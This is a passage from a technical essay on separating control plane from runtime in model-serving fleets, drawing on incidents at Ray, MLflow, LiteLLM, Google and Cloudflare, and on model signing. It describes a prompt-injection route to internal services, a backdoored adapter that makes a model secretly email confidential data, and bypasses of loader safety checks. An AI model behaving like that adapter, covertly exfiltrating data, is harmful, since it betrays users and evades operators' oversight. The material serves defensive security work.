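By late 2026 the login was becoming standard. According to Ray's release documentation, it is on by default from version 2.59 for clusters that a script starts on its own machine. If an engineer starts a cluster's main machine by hand and no token exists, Ray prints a warning and runs without a login. According to the documentation for version 2.61, starting it this way fails, and every cluster requires a token unless the operator turns the login off. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists version 2.60.1, so the stricter default may not have reached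 most users yet.

The token protects a cluster from outsiders but does little to stop an intruder who has broken into one machine. Every machine holds the same token, which never expires and is stored by default in an unencrypted file, so the intruder can read it and submit jobs to the rest. The token also cannot give different users different permissions. It therefore blocks the unauthenticated access that the ShadowRay attackers used, but it does not separate the control plane from the runtime.

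### Were these deployment errors?

Defenders of the trusted-network design can reply that these servers were set up wrongly. Ray's documentation told users to keep clusters on a controlled network, but many of the victims did not. On this view, whoever opened the port is to blame, as they would be for putting an unprotected database on the internet.

For Ray, the reply is partly right. A firewall rule does not help an operator who fails to apply it, and a login can be misconfigured too. The reply is much weaker for TorchServe, because the documentation described a safe default that the software did not have, and an operator who followed the installation guide got the unsafe configuration. Oligo found that deployment guides for Ray on Kubernetes also encouraged users to expose the dashboard on all addresses. It is hard to blame only the user for a mistake that the official instructions lead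 to.

Whether the software requires a login by default matters most when the trusted network it assumes is missing. If 2% of 10,000 clusters have no effective network protection, 200 are open to attack without a login. Requiring one would reduce that to 20 if the login were off or useless on one in ten of those clusters.

These numbers are invented, but they help in judging Anyscale's worry about false confidence. Suppose the login made operators so careless that the share of clusters without network protection doubled to 4%. Only 40 clusters would then be open, still far fewer than the 200 without a login. With q at 10%, that share would have to increase tenfold to cancel the login's benefit.

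An optional login protects far fewer clusters. The operators who turn it on are probably those who read the security documentation, and most of them will already have set up a firewall. Among clusters that are open by mistake, q may be close to 1, so nearly all 200 would stay open. Turning the token on by default therefore matters more than its original release as an option.

In eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, Neil Carpenter of the security company Orca Security argued that an interface without authentication could at least block access from outside its immediate network by default. Users who needed wider access would then have to enable it deliberately.

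The designs differ a great deal in this respect:

| Software | What a caller who can reach it may do without a credential, by default |
| --- | --- |
| Triton | Use the model, but not load or replace one |
| vLLM | Use the model, pause it and reach the command that updates weights, but not load adapters |
| TorchServe before the October 2023 fix | Load a model from any web address, which could run code |
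| Ray before 2.59 | Run any code on the cluster |
| Ray 2.61 | Nothing that submits work, because Ray requires a token |

Triton's developers also assume a trusted network, but forgetting the firewall does not by itself let strangers load a program. The incidents are therefore strong evidence against leaving management commands open by default, but weaker evidence against having them at all.

### When a trusted network is enough

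Managing models inside the serving software is adequate when everyone who can reach the server is already entitled to control it. A research group whose members can all run code on the same machines gains little from separate permissions for querying and replacing a model. If another group needs protection from the first, Ray's developers recommend a second cluster. Saglam argues that every host and service inside the trusted network boundary is in effect authorized to submit work, so the boundary should be as small as the work permits.

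The operator also has to make sure the trusted network exists. One good way is to have the platform create it, so that engineers don't have to remember to. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0, for example, automatically applies network isolation, authentication and access controls to every Ray cluster a customer creates. The operator can then test the result by trying to reach the management ports from outside.

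Requests from strangers make the boundary harder to maintain, even through a gateway, because they can cause a trusted machine to send requests to internal services. vLLM can fetch images from web addresses that users supply, and without a list of permitted sites, a user could supply the address of an internal service. Some deployments also let the model write and run code. vLLM's optional demonstration tool runs that code in a container that may be able to reach the internal network by default. An outsider could then use prompt injection to get the model to write code that attacks a service behind the firewall.

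A trusted network alone is a poor fit for the example firm because its assistant has tools. The firm could put a proxy in front of the forty servers that lets applications query the model but allows only the deployment system to load adapters. The department adapters would still load in a fraction of a second, and a stolen application key would no longer be enough to change the model. This would move part of the firm's control plane outside the runtime. An intruder already on a server could still bypass the proxy and send commands directly to the engine there.

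## The case that a central control plane is itself the greater risk

When the firm takes decisions away from its forty servers, the convenient place to put them is one central system. An intruder in that system could change what every server runs, and a mistake there could stop every server at once. Critics of central control planes think this is worse than the problem separation solves, since a break-in or a typing error on one server might have affected only that server.

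The earlier count of eight assets helps to test the security half of the objection. A break-in to a server reached all eight when the firm's programs shared one account and two after separation, but a break-in to the control plane still reaches eight. Let p be the chance that someone breaks into the runtime in a given year, and c the chance that someone breaks into the control plane. The expected number of assets within reach is roughly 8p without separation and 2p + 8c with it, so separation helps as long as

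c < 0.75p.

If p is 4%, the control plane's own risk has to stay below 3%. That ought to be easy, because a control plane deals with a few administrators and servers while the runtime takes requests from the public. But some operators leave their control systems as exposed as the runtime.

### What MLflow and LiteLLM held

MLflow is an open-source platform for developing and deploying models, with more than 60 million downloads a month. Its model registry can send notices, called webhooks, to a web address when something changes. By default, the part of the server that manages these webhooks required no login.

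MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the public record of the flaw, describes how outsiders could exploit it. A caller could ask the server to test a webhook. The server checked the webhook's address but followed redirects without checking where they led. An attacker could therefore supply a harmless address that redirected to an internal one, and MLflow would return the reply.

The attackers used this to reach cloud metadata services, the internal addresses where a rented machine gets its account credentials. According to the security company WatchTowr, cited in SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, the first attacks came within hours of the flaw receiving its catalogue number. MITRE published the record on August 17, 2026, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws two days later. MLflow 3.15.0 fixed the flaw.

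MLflow was worth attacking because of the access its machine's account had. A registry server can often read and write the storage that holds the models, and some operators give it far more access. An operator who had limited the account to the registry's own files would have lost much less.

LiteLLM's gateway holds the model providers' keys directly because it attaches them to the requests it forwards. It is part of the runtime, but it puts the keys in one place, as a control plane might.

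On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware collected environment variables, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and SSH keys, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware spread to Kubernetes clusters. The packages were available for about 40 minutes, but LiteLLM told anyone who had installed or upgraded the package during a window of more than five hours to check their systems.

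*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), an article from Mozilla.ai, says that the LiteLLM package is downloaded over 95 million times a month and that the attacker "got the keys to everything". That phrase overstates the theft, and Mozilla.ai sells a rival gateway. The malware took only what it found on each machine that installed the package, and some of those machines may have been developers' laptops with few secrets. LiteLLM's official gateway container was unaffected because its build file specifies the exact version of every package it uses.

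The way the attackers got in supports separation. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, explain that LiteLLM ran every step of its build in one shared environment, where the passwords for publishing new releases were stored in environment variables. The scanner didn't need those passwords but could read them. The build also used the newest version of the scanner, so it picked up the compromised copy automatically. Dholakia and Jaff planned to put tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments.

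A second LiteLLM flaw is better evidence that central stores attract attackers. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM Exposes Risk of Secret and Key* (2026) describes a bug in the code that checks callers' keys, which let an outsider with no key send commands to the gateway's database. The security company Sysdig saw attempts to exploit it about 36 hours after its disclosure. The attackers targeted the tables that held the providers' credentials, the configuration and the keys the gateway issues to applications.

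An operator who patched once a week could easily have been too late for both the MLflow flaw and this one. Until a patch is installed, the best protection is to block outside access to the system. Operators can usually do this for a model registry, because only staff and servers use it. A public gateway has to accept outside traffic, which is a good reason to keep the providers' keys in a separate store and let the gateway fetch only those it needs.

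### A blank field and an oversized file

The availability half of the objection is that a central control plane can cause a widespread outage even without an attacker. Two large operators have described in detail how one bad record stopped their services worldwide.

Google Cloud checks requests to its services with a program called Service Control, which runs separately in each region and reads policies, such as usage quotas, from a regional database. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's full incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). On May 29, 2025, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. It released the code region by region, but the code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the rollout.

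On June 12, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, someone inserted a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished applying the new code's off-switch worldwide within 40 minutes of the start. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a large region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they shared, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Published figures for the whole outage differ because they measure different things. Google's preliminary notice, in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), gives 3 hours, while Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues*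 (2025) lists 7 hours and 27 minutes, ending when Google formally closed the incident.

Cloudflare's outage on November 18, 2025, began with a file for a machine learning model. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and the model scores each request for the likelihood that a bot sent it. The file lists the model's features, which are the traits used to score a request. Cloudflare regenerates the file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network. The example firm would call this file part of the release.

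According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplies the list at 11:05 UTC. The query that generates the file then returned many features twice. The list normally had about 60 entries, and the software that handles traffic had reserved memory for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it.

The database change was rolled out gradually, which made the fault harder to find. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file on an updated machine but a good file on an old one, so the whole network kept failing and recovering. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which runs on someone else's infrastructure, went down by coincidence.

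Customer traffic started failing at 11:28 according to the timeline in Cloudflare's post-mortem, or 11:20 according to its opening paragraph. Engineers stopped the automatic updates at 14:24, then put an earlier copy of the file into the distribution system and restarted the traffic software. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

The systems that failed at these two companies did not run large language models, but Google has had a similar fault in one that does. On February 27, 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that serves all its Gemini models (Google Cloud, 2026). Certain requests then caused the filter to lose capacity, and customers in the United States and on the global endpoint received errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, until Google restored the previous configuration. The fault affected every Gemini model on Google's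 Vertex AI platform. If the firm sent all its traffic through one shared safety classifier, a bad setting in that classifier could have the same effect.

These reports are strong evidence that central systems spread mistakes quickly, but weaker evidence for letting each server manage itself. Once Cloudflare's engineers had stopped the bad copies of the file, they took six minutes to test and distribute the good one. Without central distribution, they would have had to replace the file separately on machines in hundreds of cities.

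### Running on the last good instructions

Operators can reduce these risks without giving up central control. The simplest measure is for each server to keep a local copy of the last instructions that worked. The server replaces that copy only after checking that it can read and use the new instructions. If the check fails, or if nothing arrives because the control plane is down, the server keeps using its saved copy.

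Cloudflare (2026) has adopted an approach it calls "fail stale" where possible. If its database produced another unusable feature file, the traffic software would reject it and keep using the previous one, leaving bot detection only slightly out of date.

Each of the firm's servers would need the signed release record, the settings and the 140 GB of weights on its own disk. It could then restart while the control plane was down. A new server would still have to wait for the control plane to come back, so the firm could not add capacity during the outage.

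A local copy does not protect against instructions that are wrong but readable. On February 20, 2026, Cloudflare deployed a cleanup task for blocks of internet addresses that belong to its customers. The task was supposed to query a central database for the blocks awaiting deletion. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that the task sent the query with an empty value, which the database server treated as a request for every block. The task then began to delete them all. Every deletion was a valid instruction, and a server that checked only the format would have carried it out.

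The task worked through the list one part at a time, so an engineer could stop it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. The last customers got their service back about five hours after the first withdrawals. Cloudflare kept customers' chosen settings and the live state of the network in the same database, so there was no clean earlier version to return to. The company now plans to serve traffic from snapshots of the database, so that if the database goes wrong again, engineers can go back to an earlier snapshot while they repair it.

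Engineers also need a way to reach their systems when their normal tools fail. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, which slowed its staff during the November outage. Many customers could not log in to the control panel because the login page used a Cloudflare bot check that had stopped working. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 important services and practised using it in a drill with more than 200 people. Emergency access has to be powerful to be useful, so it also gives an intruder another route to the whole fleet.

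### Sending changes out in stages

Staged distribution limits how many servers a bad change can reach before someone notices. The firm could send release 8 to one server, wait ten minutes, and continue to the rest in larger groups if nothing looked wrong. A fault that appeared immediately would affect about 7,500 requests in those ten minutes, compared with 300,000 if the firm sent the release to all forty servers at once.

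Cloudflare already released software this way, starting with its own employees' traffic and then moving to customers on its free plan. It did not do so for configuration, because it wanted to respond within seconds when bots and attackers changed their methods. On December 5, 2025, less than three weeks after the first outage, another instant configuration change cut off 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare had been trying to protect its customers from a newly discovered flaw in other software. By spring 2026, it was sending most configuration changes out in stages, with software that monitors each stage and automatically reverses the change if error rates rise.

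A staged rollout only catches faults that appear during the rollout. Google's code reached every region safely because nothing triggered its fault, and the data that later triggered it went everywhere at once. The firm should therefore stage its policies and settings as well as its software, and send test requests that use whatever is new.

The monitoring also has to measure answer quality. A model that gives slightly worse answers is harder to detect than a crashed server, because it may produce no errors at all. Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 went on for weeks before its cause was clear. For changes that affect answers, ten minutes is probably too short, and the firm would need to compare the quality of the new answers with the old.

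If the firm has to withdraw a release that is leaking data, it won't want to wait through several stages. It could let withdrawals skip the stages, but a mistaken withdrawal would then stop the whole fleet. One compromise is to let urgent orders switch the servers only to another approved release already on their disks.

### Separate control planes for separate regions

Splitting the control plane is another way to contain a failure. If each of four regions has ten servers and its own control plane, one mistake or break-in would affect ten servers rather than all forty.

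The firm would then have four systems to protect and maintain. If each were as likely to fail as the single one, the average number of servers lost per year would stay the same, since failures would be four times as common and a quarter as large. But the firm would rarely lose everything at once, which is a large benefit for a service that can send its users to another region.

Service Control shows how easily operators can lose this benefit. It ran separately in each region, but all the regions used the same code and received the same policies within seconds, so they failed together. Google later promised to copy such data in stages, with enough time between them to detect problems.

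Hidden dependencies can have the same effect. On October 20, 2026, a power failure shut down one of the three zones in Google's London region. The other two had power, but some of their customers also suffered errors. Google Cloud attributes these mainly to the sudden rush of work from the failed zone and to control planes that depended on components inside it. The disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes. The firm could look for such dependencies by switching off one region's control plane and watching the other three.

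### Failing open and failing closed

A server may have no good instructions to fall back on, or a check it relies on may stop responding. A system that fails open then lets requests through without the check, while one that fails closed refuses them.

Whether a check should fail open depends on what it protects. After the June outage, Google promised that Service Control would fail open, so that requests would still go through if a check broke. Skipping a quota check for an hour does Google little harm, but skipping a permission check would let strangers into other people's data.

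Cloudflare now decides case by case whether to fail open or closed. Its bot detection lets traffic through if neither the new file nor the old one is usable, because customers would rather admit some bots than turn everyone away. But failing open requires a sensible default value. In the November outage, Cloudflare's older traffic software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had set their sites to block suspected bots therefore turned away many real visitors, almost as if the software had failed closed.

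In the example firm, a server that cannot verify release 8 should refuse to start it and keep running release 7. If the system that counts each department's usage fails, the assistant can keep answering. The safety classifier is the hardest case. Letting requests through whenever the classifier is down gives attackers a reason to crash it, but refusing them lets anyone who can crash it shut down the assistant. As a compromise, the firm could keep the assistant answering but switch off its tools, since a manipulated model can do less harm when it can only produce text.

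### Checking a server without trusting the control plane

The measures described so far mostly deal with accidents. An intruder who takes over the control plane may use it to run a tampered release on the servers and report that nothing is wrong. Hardware attestation lets an outsider, such as a customer or an auditor, check what a server runs without relying on that report.

It uses a component, in the processor or beside it, that holds a secret key and whose maker vouches for it. As the server starts, the component records a digest of each piece of software before it runs. The outsider sends the server a random number. The component signs that number together with the digests, which proves the answer is fresh and comes from genuine hardware. The outsider then compares the digests with those of the release the server should be running. A tampered serving image would produce a different digest,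 and the intruder could not forge the signature without the key.

For an AI model, the check has to cover more than the serving image, because a server could run the correct software with the wrong model and still pass. The firm would need the image to compute digests of the weights, adapter and system prompt as it loads them, and to include those digests in the signed answer.

The outsider also needs a trustworthy list of correct digests. If the control plane publishes that list, an intruder there can add the tampered release's digest. The list therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as a public log whose entries nobody can edit.

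Attestation usually describes what the server loaded, so it may miss an intruder who later exploits a flaw in approved software. It also requires trust in the hardware's maker, and it does nothing to prevent outages. If servers had to pass the check before starting, the checking service would be another central system that could stop them all.

### How old can instructions be?

A server that keeps running while the control plane is unreachable will miss any order sent during that time. Suppose the firm discovers that release 8 leaks users' data and withdraws it during such an outage. The servers have release 8 as their last known good state, so they keep serving it. They also cannot distinguish an accidental outage from a deliberate one, so an attacker who wants a flawed release to stay in use only has to block the connection to the control plane.

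The usual answer is a maximum age for instructions. Each time a server reaches the control plane, it receives a fresh signed statement that its release is still allowed. If the newest statement is older than the maximum age T, the server stops. T then has to satisfy two conditions:

D + i < T ≤ X.

D is the longest outage the firm wants to survive, i is the interval between checks, and X is the longest the firm can tolerate a withdrawn release staying in service. The interval matters because the newest statement may already be as old as the interval when the outage begins.

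The outages described above give a rough idea of D. They lasted about 2 hours (the Gemini safety filter), 2 hours 40 minutes (Google's slowest region in June 2025), 3 hours (most of Cloudflare's traffic in November), 5 hours (Cloudflare's address blocks) and 6 hours (Google's London region). If the firm's control plane were down for similar periods, different values of T would have these effects:

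| Maximum age | Outages the fleet would survive | Answers from a withdrawn release, one server cut off | Answers from a withdrawn release, all forty cut off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | None of the five | 11,250 | 450,000 |
| 1 hour | None of the five | 45,000 | 1.8 million |
| 4 hours | Three | 180,000 | 7.2 million |
| 8 hours | All five | 360,000 | 14.4 million |

The last two columns show worst cases, in which a release is withdrawn just after the servers lose contact. Even so, no value of T looks acceptable. If the firm can tolerate serving a withdrawn release for only one hour, a single maximum age would have shut down the assistant in all five outages.

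One solution is to set different time limits for different powers, so that a short outage only reduces what the assistant can do. After an hour without contact with the control plane, the servers could stop using databases and outside services but continue to answer questions. After eight hours, they could stop altogether.

Another is to send withdrawals by a second route. A list of withdrawn releases is tiny, and the firm can sign it and place copies with two or three unrelated hosting companies. The servers could then receive withdrawals even while the main control plane was down. The eight-hour limit would matter only if they lost contact with every copy, which would suggest that someone was blocking them.

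The firm should also keep its servers from all acting at once. If they lost contact together and had the same T, they would all stop within about a minute. When the control plane returned, they would all request instructions at the same time, as the copies of Service Control did in us-central1. Forty servers are too few to overload much, but a larger operator should add a random delay to each server's retries and lengthen the delay after every failure.

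### The price of separation

Every additional component also makes a system slower and gives it more ways to fail. Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026) provide one of the few concrete counts in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*. The assistant they built for investment managers uses components in separate containers to handle access, coordination, the language model, stored knowledge and actions such as submitting a trade.

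In the main example, a manager asks about the carbon intensity of a portfolio of four companies. The answer took 27 exchanges between components, counting each request and reply separately. Across seven questions, the number ranged from 5, for a question the assistant declined, to 41, for a comparison between two years.

Yu and colleagues did not measure the effect on speed, cost or security, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of the scale. If each exchange added a millisecond of network delay, 27 exchanges would add 27 milliseconds, which few users would notice in an answer that takes several seconds. Reliability is more of a concern, because if each exchange failed once in 10,000 times, about one question in 370 would hit a failure unless the software retried.

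These figures apply to components that handle every request, but the kind of control plane the firm needs stays out of the request path. If each of the forty servers checks for instructions once a minute, the fleet makes 40 checks for every 30,000 requests it answers. Separating the control plane therefore has almost no effect on speed. The main drawbacks are the engineers' time it requires and the new kinds of outage described above.

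Yu and colleagues also say it is worth physically separating components when they need different credentials or levels of trust, have to grow at different rates, or change at different speeds. Otherwise they can share a machine, provided it stays clear which component owns each decision and where the system enforces it. The researchers warn that a division in the design becomes a security boundary only if credentials, privileges and failures are separate too.

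The firm's control plane and runtime differ in all these respects. They need different permissions and levels of trust. The runtime needs forty servers and operates on a timescale of seconds, while the control plane might need two servers and handles releases that change every few weeks. Within the control plane, the registry and the policy settings have similar users and could reasonably share a machine, but the approval system should have its own credentials and administrators to preserve the two-key arrangement described earlier.

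## Does the registry decide what is loaded, or only record it?

A model registry can list release 8 as the version in production while one of the servers runs something else. A registry entry is a security boundary only if nothing can run without matching it. In some firms, each server compares its files with the registry's entry and loads only those that match. In others, the registry is only a catalogue that engineers update, and a server loads whatever is at the location in its settings.

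A catalogue is enough for many teams that manage models on a trusted network, because they mostly need to know which version produced which result. The example firm needs more, because it wants all forty servers to run exactly the approved release, even if an intruder or a hurried engineer has swapped a file.

### How a publisher signs a model

The main open standard for this is the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format.

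The publisher first computes a digest of each file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing one byte produces a different number. Nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same digest.

The publisher then lists every file's path and digest in a manifest. If the files are f₁ to fₙ and H is the hash function, the manifest is

M = {(path₁, H(f₁)), …, (pathₙ, H(fₙ))}.

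Finally, the publisher signs the whole manifest, M, with a private key and stores the signature in a separate file beside the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains why one signature over the manifest is better than one per file. Separate signatures would give users more to fetch and check, and the files could come from different versions of the model. Someone could pair new weights with an old tokenizer, for example, and both signatures would still be valid.

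To check the model, a server confirms that the signature on M is valid and comes from an identity the firm trusts, then recomputes the digest of every file and compares it with M. A server that already holds the publisher's public key can do this while the control plane is down. If one processor core hashes 2 GB a second, the firm's 140 GB of weights take 70 seconds, or about nine seconds with eight cores and a fast enough disk.

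CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also recommends checking the signature as late as possible, ideally just before loading the model from disk into memory.

Several large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025, are also signed, according to Crouse's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (2025). OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, automatically signs each model with the uploader's identity. This requires no extra work from the uploader, but a signature added at upload cannot reveal earlier changes to the model.

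A signature protects only the users who check it, and checking seems to be rare. According to the abstract of a June DevConf.CZ talk, *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), operators sign and verify container images but "almost never" do the same for AI models. This is the speaker's impression, not a survey result. The tools are also new. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the library that implements the standard, was still labeled alpha in October 2025.

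### Names that change owners

A digest depends only on a file's content, so nobody can make it refer to something else. Names, tags such as "latest" and stage labels such as "production" are entries in a table, and anyone who can edit the table can point them at different files.

If the firm's servers load whichever release has the "production" label, whoever can move that label controls what all forty servers run. Even without an attacker, a server that restarts just before an engineer moves the label will run a different release from one that restarts just after, and both will appear to be running "production".

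Public names can also change owners. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's username and the model's name. When an author deletes their account, anyone can register that username. In 2025, Unit 42 showed that an attacker could take over an abandoned username and upload a malicious model under the original model's name. Programs that fetched the model by name would then download the attacker's version.

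Deleting an account breaks those programs until someone takes the name, so their owners may notice. But when an author transfers a model to a new owner, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the old author then deletes their account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect stops working and users receive the attacker's model with no interruption.

Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both still offered models whose authors had left Hugging Face. The researchers registered some of the account names those authors had given up, uploaded models containing their own code and deployed them through the platforms. On each platform, they gained access to the environment that served the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

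Vertex AI had marked the model as verified for deployment, and the mark stayed with the name after the content changed. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. But a daily scan can leave a name open for up to a day, and once an attacker registers it, the account may no longer look abandoned.

Unit 42 recommends loading a model by its commit identifier, which Hugging Face's version-control system computes from the content. An attacker who takes over the name cannot give different files the same identifier, so the download would fail. This helps only if the firm chose the commit while the model was still genuine. Unit 42 also suggests scanning important models and copying them into storage the firm controls.

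### Checking a release before it starts

Operators can already run admission checks on container images. Kubernetes (2023) describes a controller that checks an image's signature before any machine downloads it, and refuses to start the program if the check fails. The machine must then fetch the image by the digest that the controller checked, because the tag could point to a different image by then.

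Sigstore, an open-source signing project, has built an early equivalent for models, which it describes in *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*. When an engineer starts a model server that carries a certain label, the software adds a small program that runs first and checks the model files on the attached storage against their signature. If they don't match, the program stops with an error and the model server never starts.

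The software ignores any server without the label, so an engineer can start a server with any model by leaving off the label. To prevent this, the firm would need a second rule that rejects unlabelled model servers. The DevConf.CZ talk proposes a similar rule, using the policy tool Kyverno to block programs that refer to unsigned models.

The person who deploys a server can also weaken the check. According to Sigstore's *model-validation-operator*, notes attached to an individual server override the general policy. One such note makes the checker accept files that the signature doesn't cover. The firm should reject these notes as well, or complying with the check will be optional.

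Even a strict check at startup covers only some of the ways that weights and code can reach memory:

| Route into memory | Covered by a check of the model folder at startup? |
| --- | --- |
| Files already in the folder | Yes |
| Files that someone changes after the check | No |
| Files that the serving software downloads itself | No |
| An adapter that someone loads by command | No |
| New weights that a training program sends to a running server | No |

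Sigstore's software can repeat the check, for instance every ten minutes. If a later check fails, the software logs the error and marks the model server as not ready, but leaves it running. Kubernetes then normally stops sending requests to the server. The repeated check still reads the folder on disk, so it would miss an altered adapter that someone had loaded from elsewhere.

### The gap between checking and loading

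A check can also fail because the software examines one thing and loads another, as in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Some models come with their own code, which the library is supposed to refuse to run until the user approves it. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, July 27, 2026) describes several ways around this safeguard.

One flaw arose because the library downloaded a model in two separate requests. The first fetched the configuration file, which the library checked for custom code, and the second fetched everything else. Unless the user had named a version, each request took the newest one at that moment. If the repository changed between requests, the library could approve one version and run code from another.

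In Zaban and Shani's tests, this window lasted about 0.3 seconds and opened only for users without a saved copy of the model. An attacker would be unlikely to catch a particular user, but a popular model has many users. With 10,000 fresh downloads a day, spread evenly, there is roughly a 3% chance that someone is inside the window at any given moment.

Other flaws did not depend on timing. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that the library ran its check during the download step, so loading a model from a local folder skipped the check. Unit 42's advice to keep copies in controlled storage is sound, but loading such a copy with this library would have bypassed the check. In another flaw, the check and the loader used different rules to recognise custom code, so the loader could run a file that the check had missed.

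Hugging Face fixed these flaws in version 0.38.0, released on April 30, 2026, according to Zaban and Shani, or May 1, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. The fix moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. This is a much better place for it because a model can arrive by several routes, but custom code must go through the loading step before it can run.

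Zaban and Shani found a related problem in transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models. Even after a user had approved a model's code, some parts of the library could fetch a newer version and run it with only a warning.

In Hadad's attack on Vertex AI, described earlier, the attacker used a similar gap to replace a model about a second before Google's service read it. The firm's loader can close such gaps for weights by computing the digest from the same bytes it copies into memory. If the serving software does not support this, the firm can make the model folder read-only from before the check begins until loading finishes. An ordinary program on the same machine could not undo that setting, though an intruder with full control of the server could.

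### Adapters need signatures too

When a server adds an adapter to a signed base model, the base model's signature remains valid because none of its files have changed. But the model's output now depends on both sets of weights, so a signed base model with an unsigned adapter is an unverified release.

In September 2026, Red Hat reproduced a demonstration of this by Origin, a security company. Origin had trained a 35 MB adapter for a small open model with half a billion parameters. With the adapter loaded, the model answered ordinary requests normally, but when a prompt contained confidential drug research, it also tried to email the data to an outside address without mentioning this in its reply. The demonstration used a mock email tool.

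Red Hat tried only four prompts, so its test gives little idea of how reliably such an adapter would work, especially with a larger model. But it does show that a small file can introduce harmful behaviour without changing the base model its publisher signed. Red Hat loaded and removed the adapter while the server was running, which left no file behind, so a later inspection of the disk would have found nothing wrong.

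According to Red Hat, scanning the adapter file cannot reveal this kind of behaviour. The weights contain no suspicious phrase to search for, and any adapter is supposed to change how the model behaves. Red Hat therefore advises operators to sign their adapters, identify them by digest and load them only at startup.

The firm adds its department adapters while the servers run to avoid frequent restarts, and loading only at startup would bring those restarts back. It could still load adapters at run time if a small program in front of the serving software checked each adapter's digest against the signed release record. Hashing a 200 MB adapter takes about 0.1 seconds at 2 GB a second, so updates would remain fast. The firm would also have to block every other route to the loading command, including the one that vLLM opens to anyone with an ordinary application key.

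The release record should list the digests of the base model and the adapter together, because signing them separately doesn't stop someone from combining two signed parts that nobody has tested together. With two base models and fifty adapters, there are 100 possible pairs, and the firm may have approved only fifty of them. CoSAI likewise recommends a new signature whenever someone deliberately modifies a model, for example by fine-tuning it.

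### One altered adapter among forty servers

Suppose the firm has finished moving to release 8. An attacker steals an application key and uses it to load an altered adapter on server 40, from a folder outside the release. The registry no longer matches what the server has loaded, a problem known as registry drift. Drift can also happen by accident, such as when an engineer forgets to remove a test adapter or an update fails halfway.

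What the firm sees depends on where it looks:

| What the firm examines | Servers 1 to 39 | Server 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The registry | Release 8, approved | Release 8, approved |
| Digests of the files in the release folder | Match | Match |
| Digests of what the serving software has loaded | Match | Adapter differs |

The registry shows forty correct servers because it records what the control plane ordered. The files in the release folder are also correct, since the attacker never touched them. The problem is visible only in the digests of the loaded artifacts, so the serving software has to compute a digest each time it loads an artifact and report that digest to the control plane.

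The interval between comparisons determines how many altered answers reach users. Server 40 handles 12.5 requests a second. If the attacker loads the adapter at a random time and every request uses it, the firm can expect these numbers before the next comparison:

| Interval between comparisons | Altered answers on average | Altered answers at worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 375 | 750 |
| 10 minutes | 3,750 | 7,500 |
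| 1 hour | 22,500 | 45,000 |
| 1 day | 540,000 | 1.08 million |

If the firm can tolerate at most N altered answers from one server, the interval in seconds must be no more than N/12.5. A limit of 1,000 answers gives 80 seconds. The firm's servers already contact the control plane once a minute, and a digest is 32 bytes, so they can include it in every message. They can report the digests they computed when loading instead of hashing 140 GB each time.

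An attacker who removes the adapter quickly may still escape detection. If the adapter stays loaded for 30 seconds and comparisons are ten minutes apart, there is only a 5% chance that one happens during that time. The firm can fix this by having each server report everything it has loaded since the last comparison, including artifacts it has since removed. A proxy that logs every loading command would provide a second record, outside the server.

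The comparison also has to allow for updates. While the firm moves from release 7 to release 8, some servers will correctly run the older one. The control plane should compare the release each server is running with the release assigned to it, or every update will set off false alarms and engineers will learn to ignore them.

All of this relies on server 40's reports being accurate. That is a reasonable assumption when an attacker has only an application key, because the key gives no control over the reporting software. But an attacker who controls the whole server could send the expected digests while running something else. Hardware attestation would make this harder, provided it covers adapters loaded after startup.

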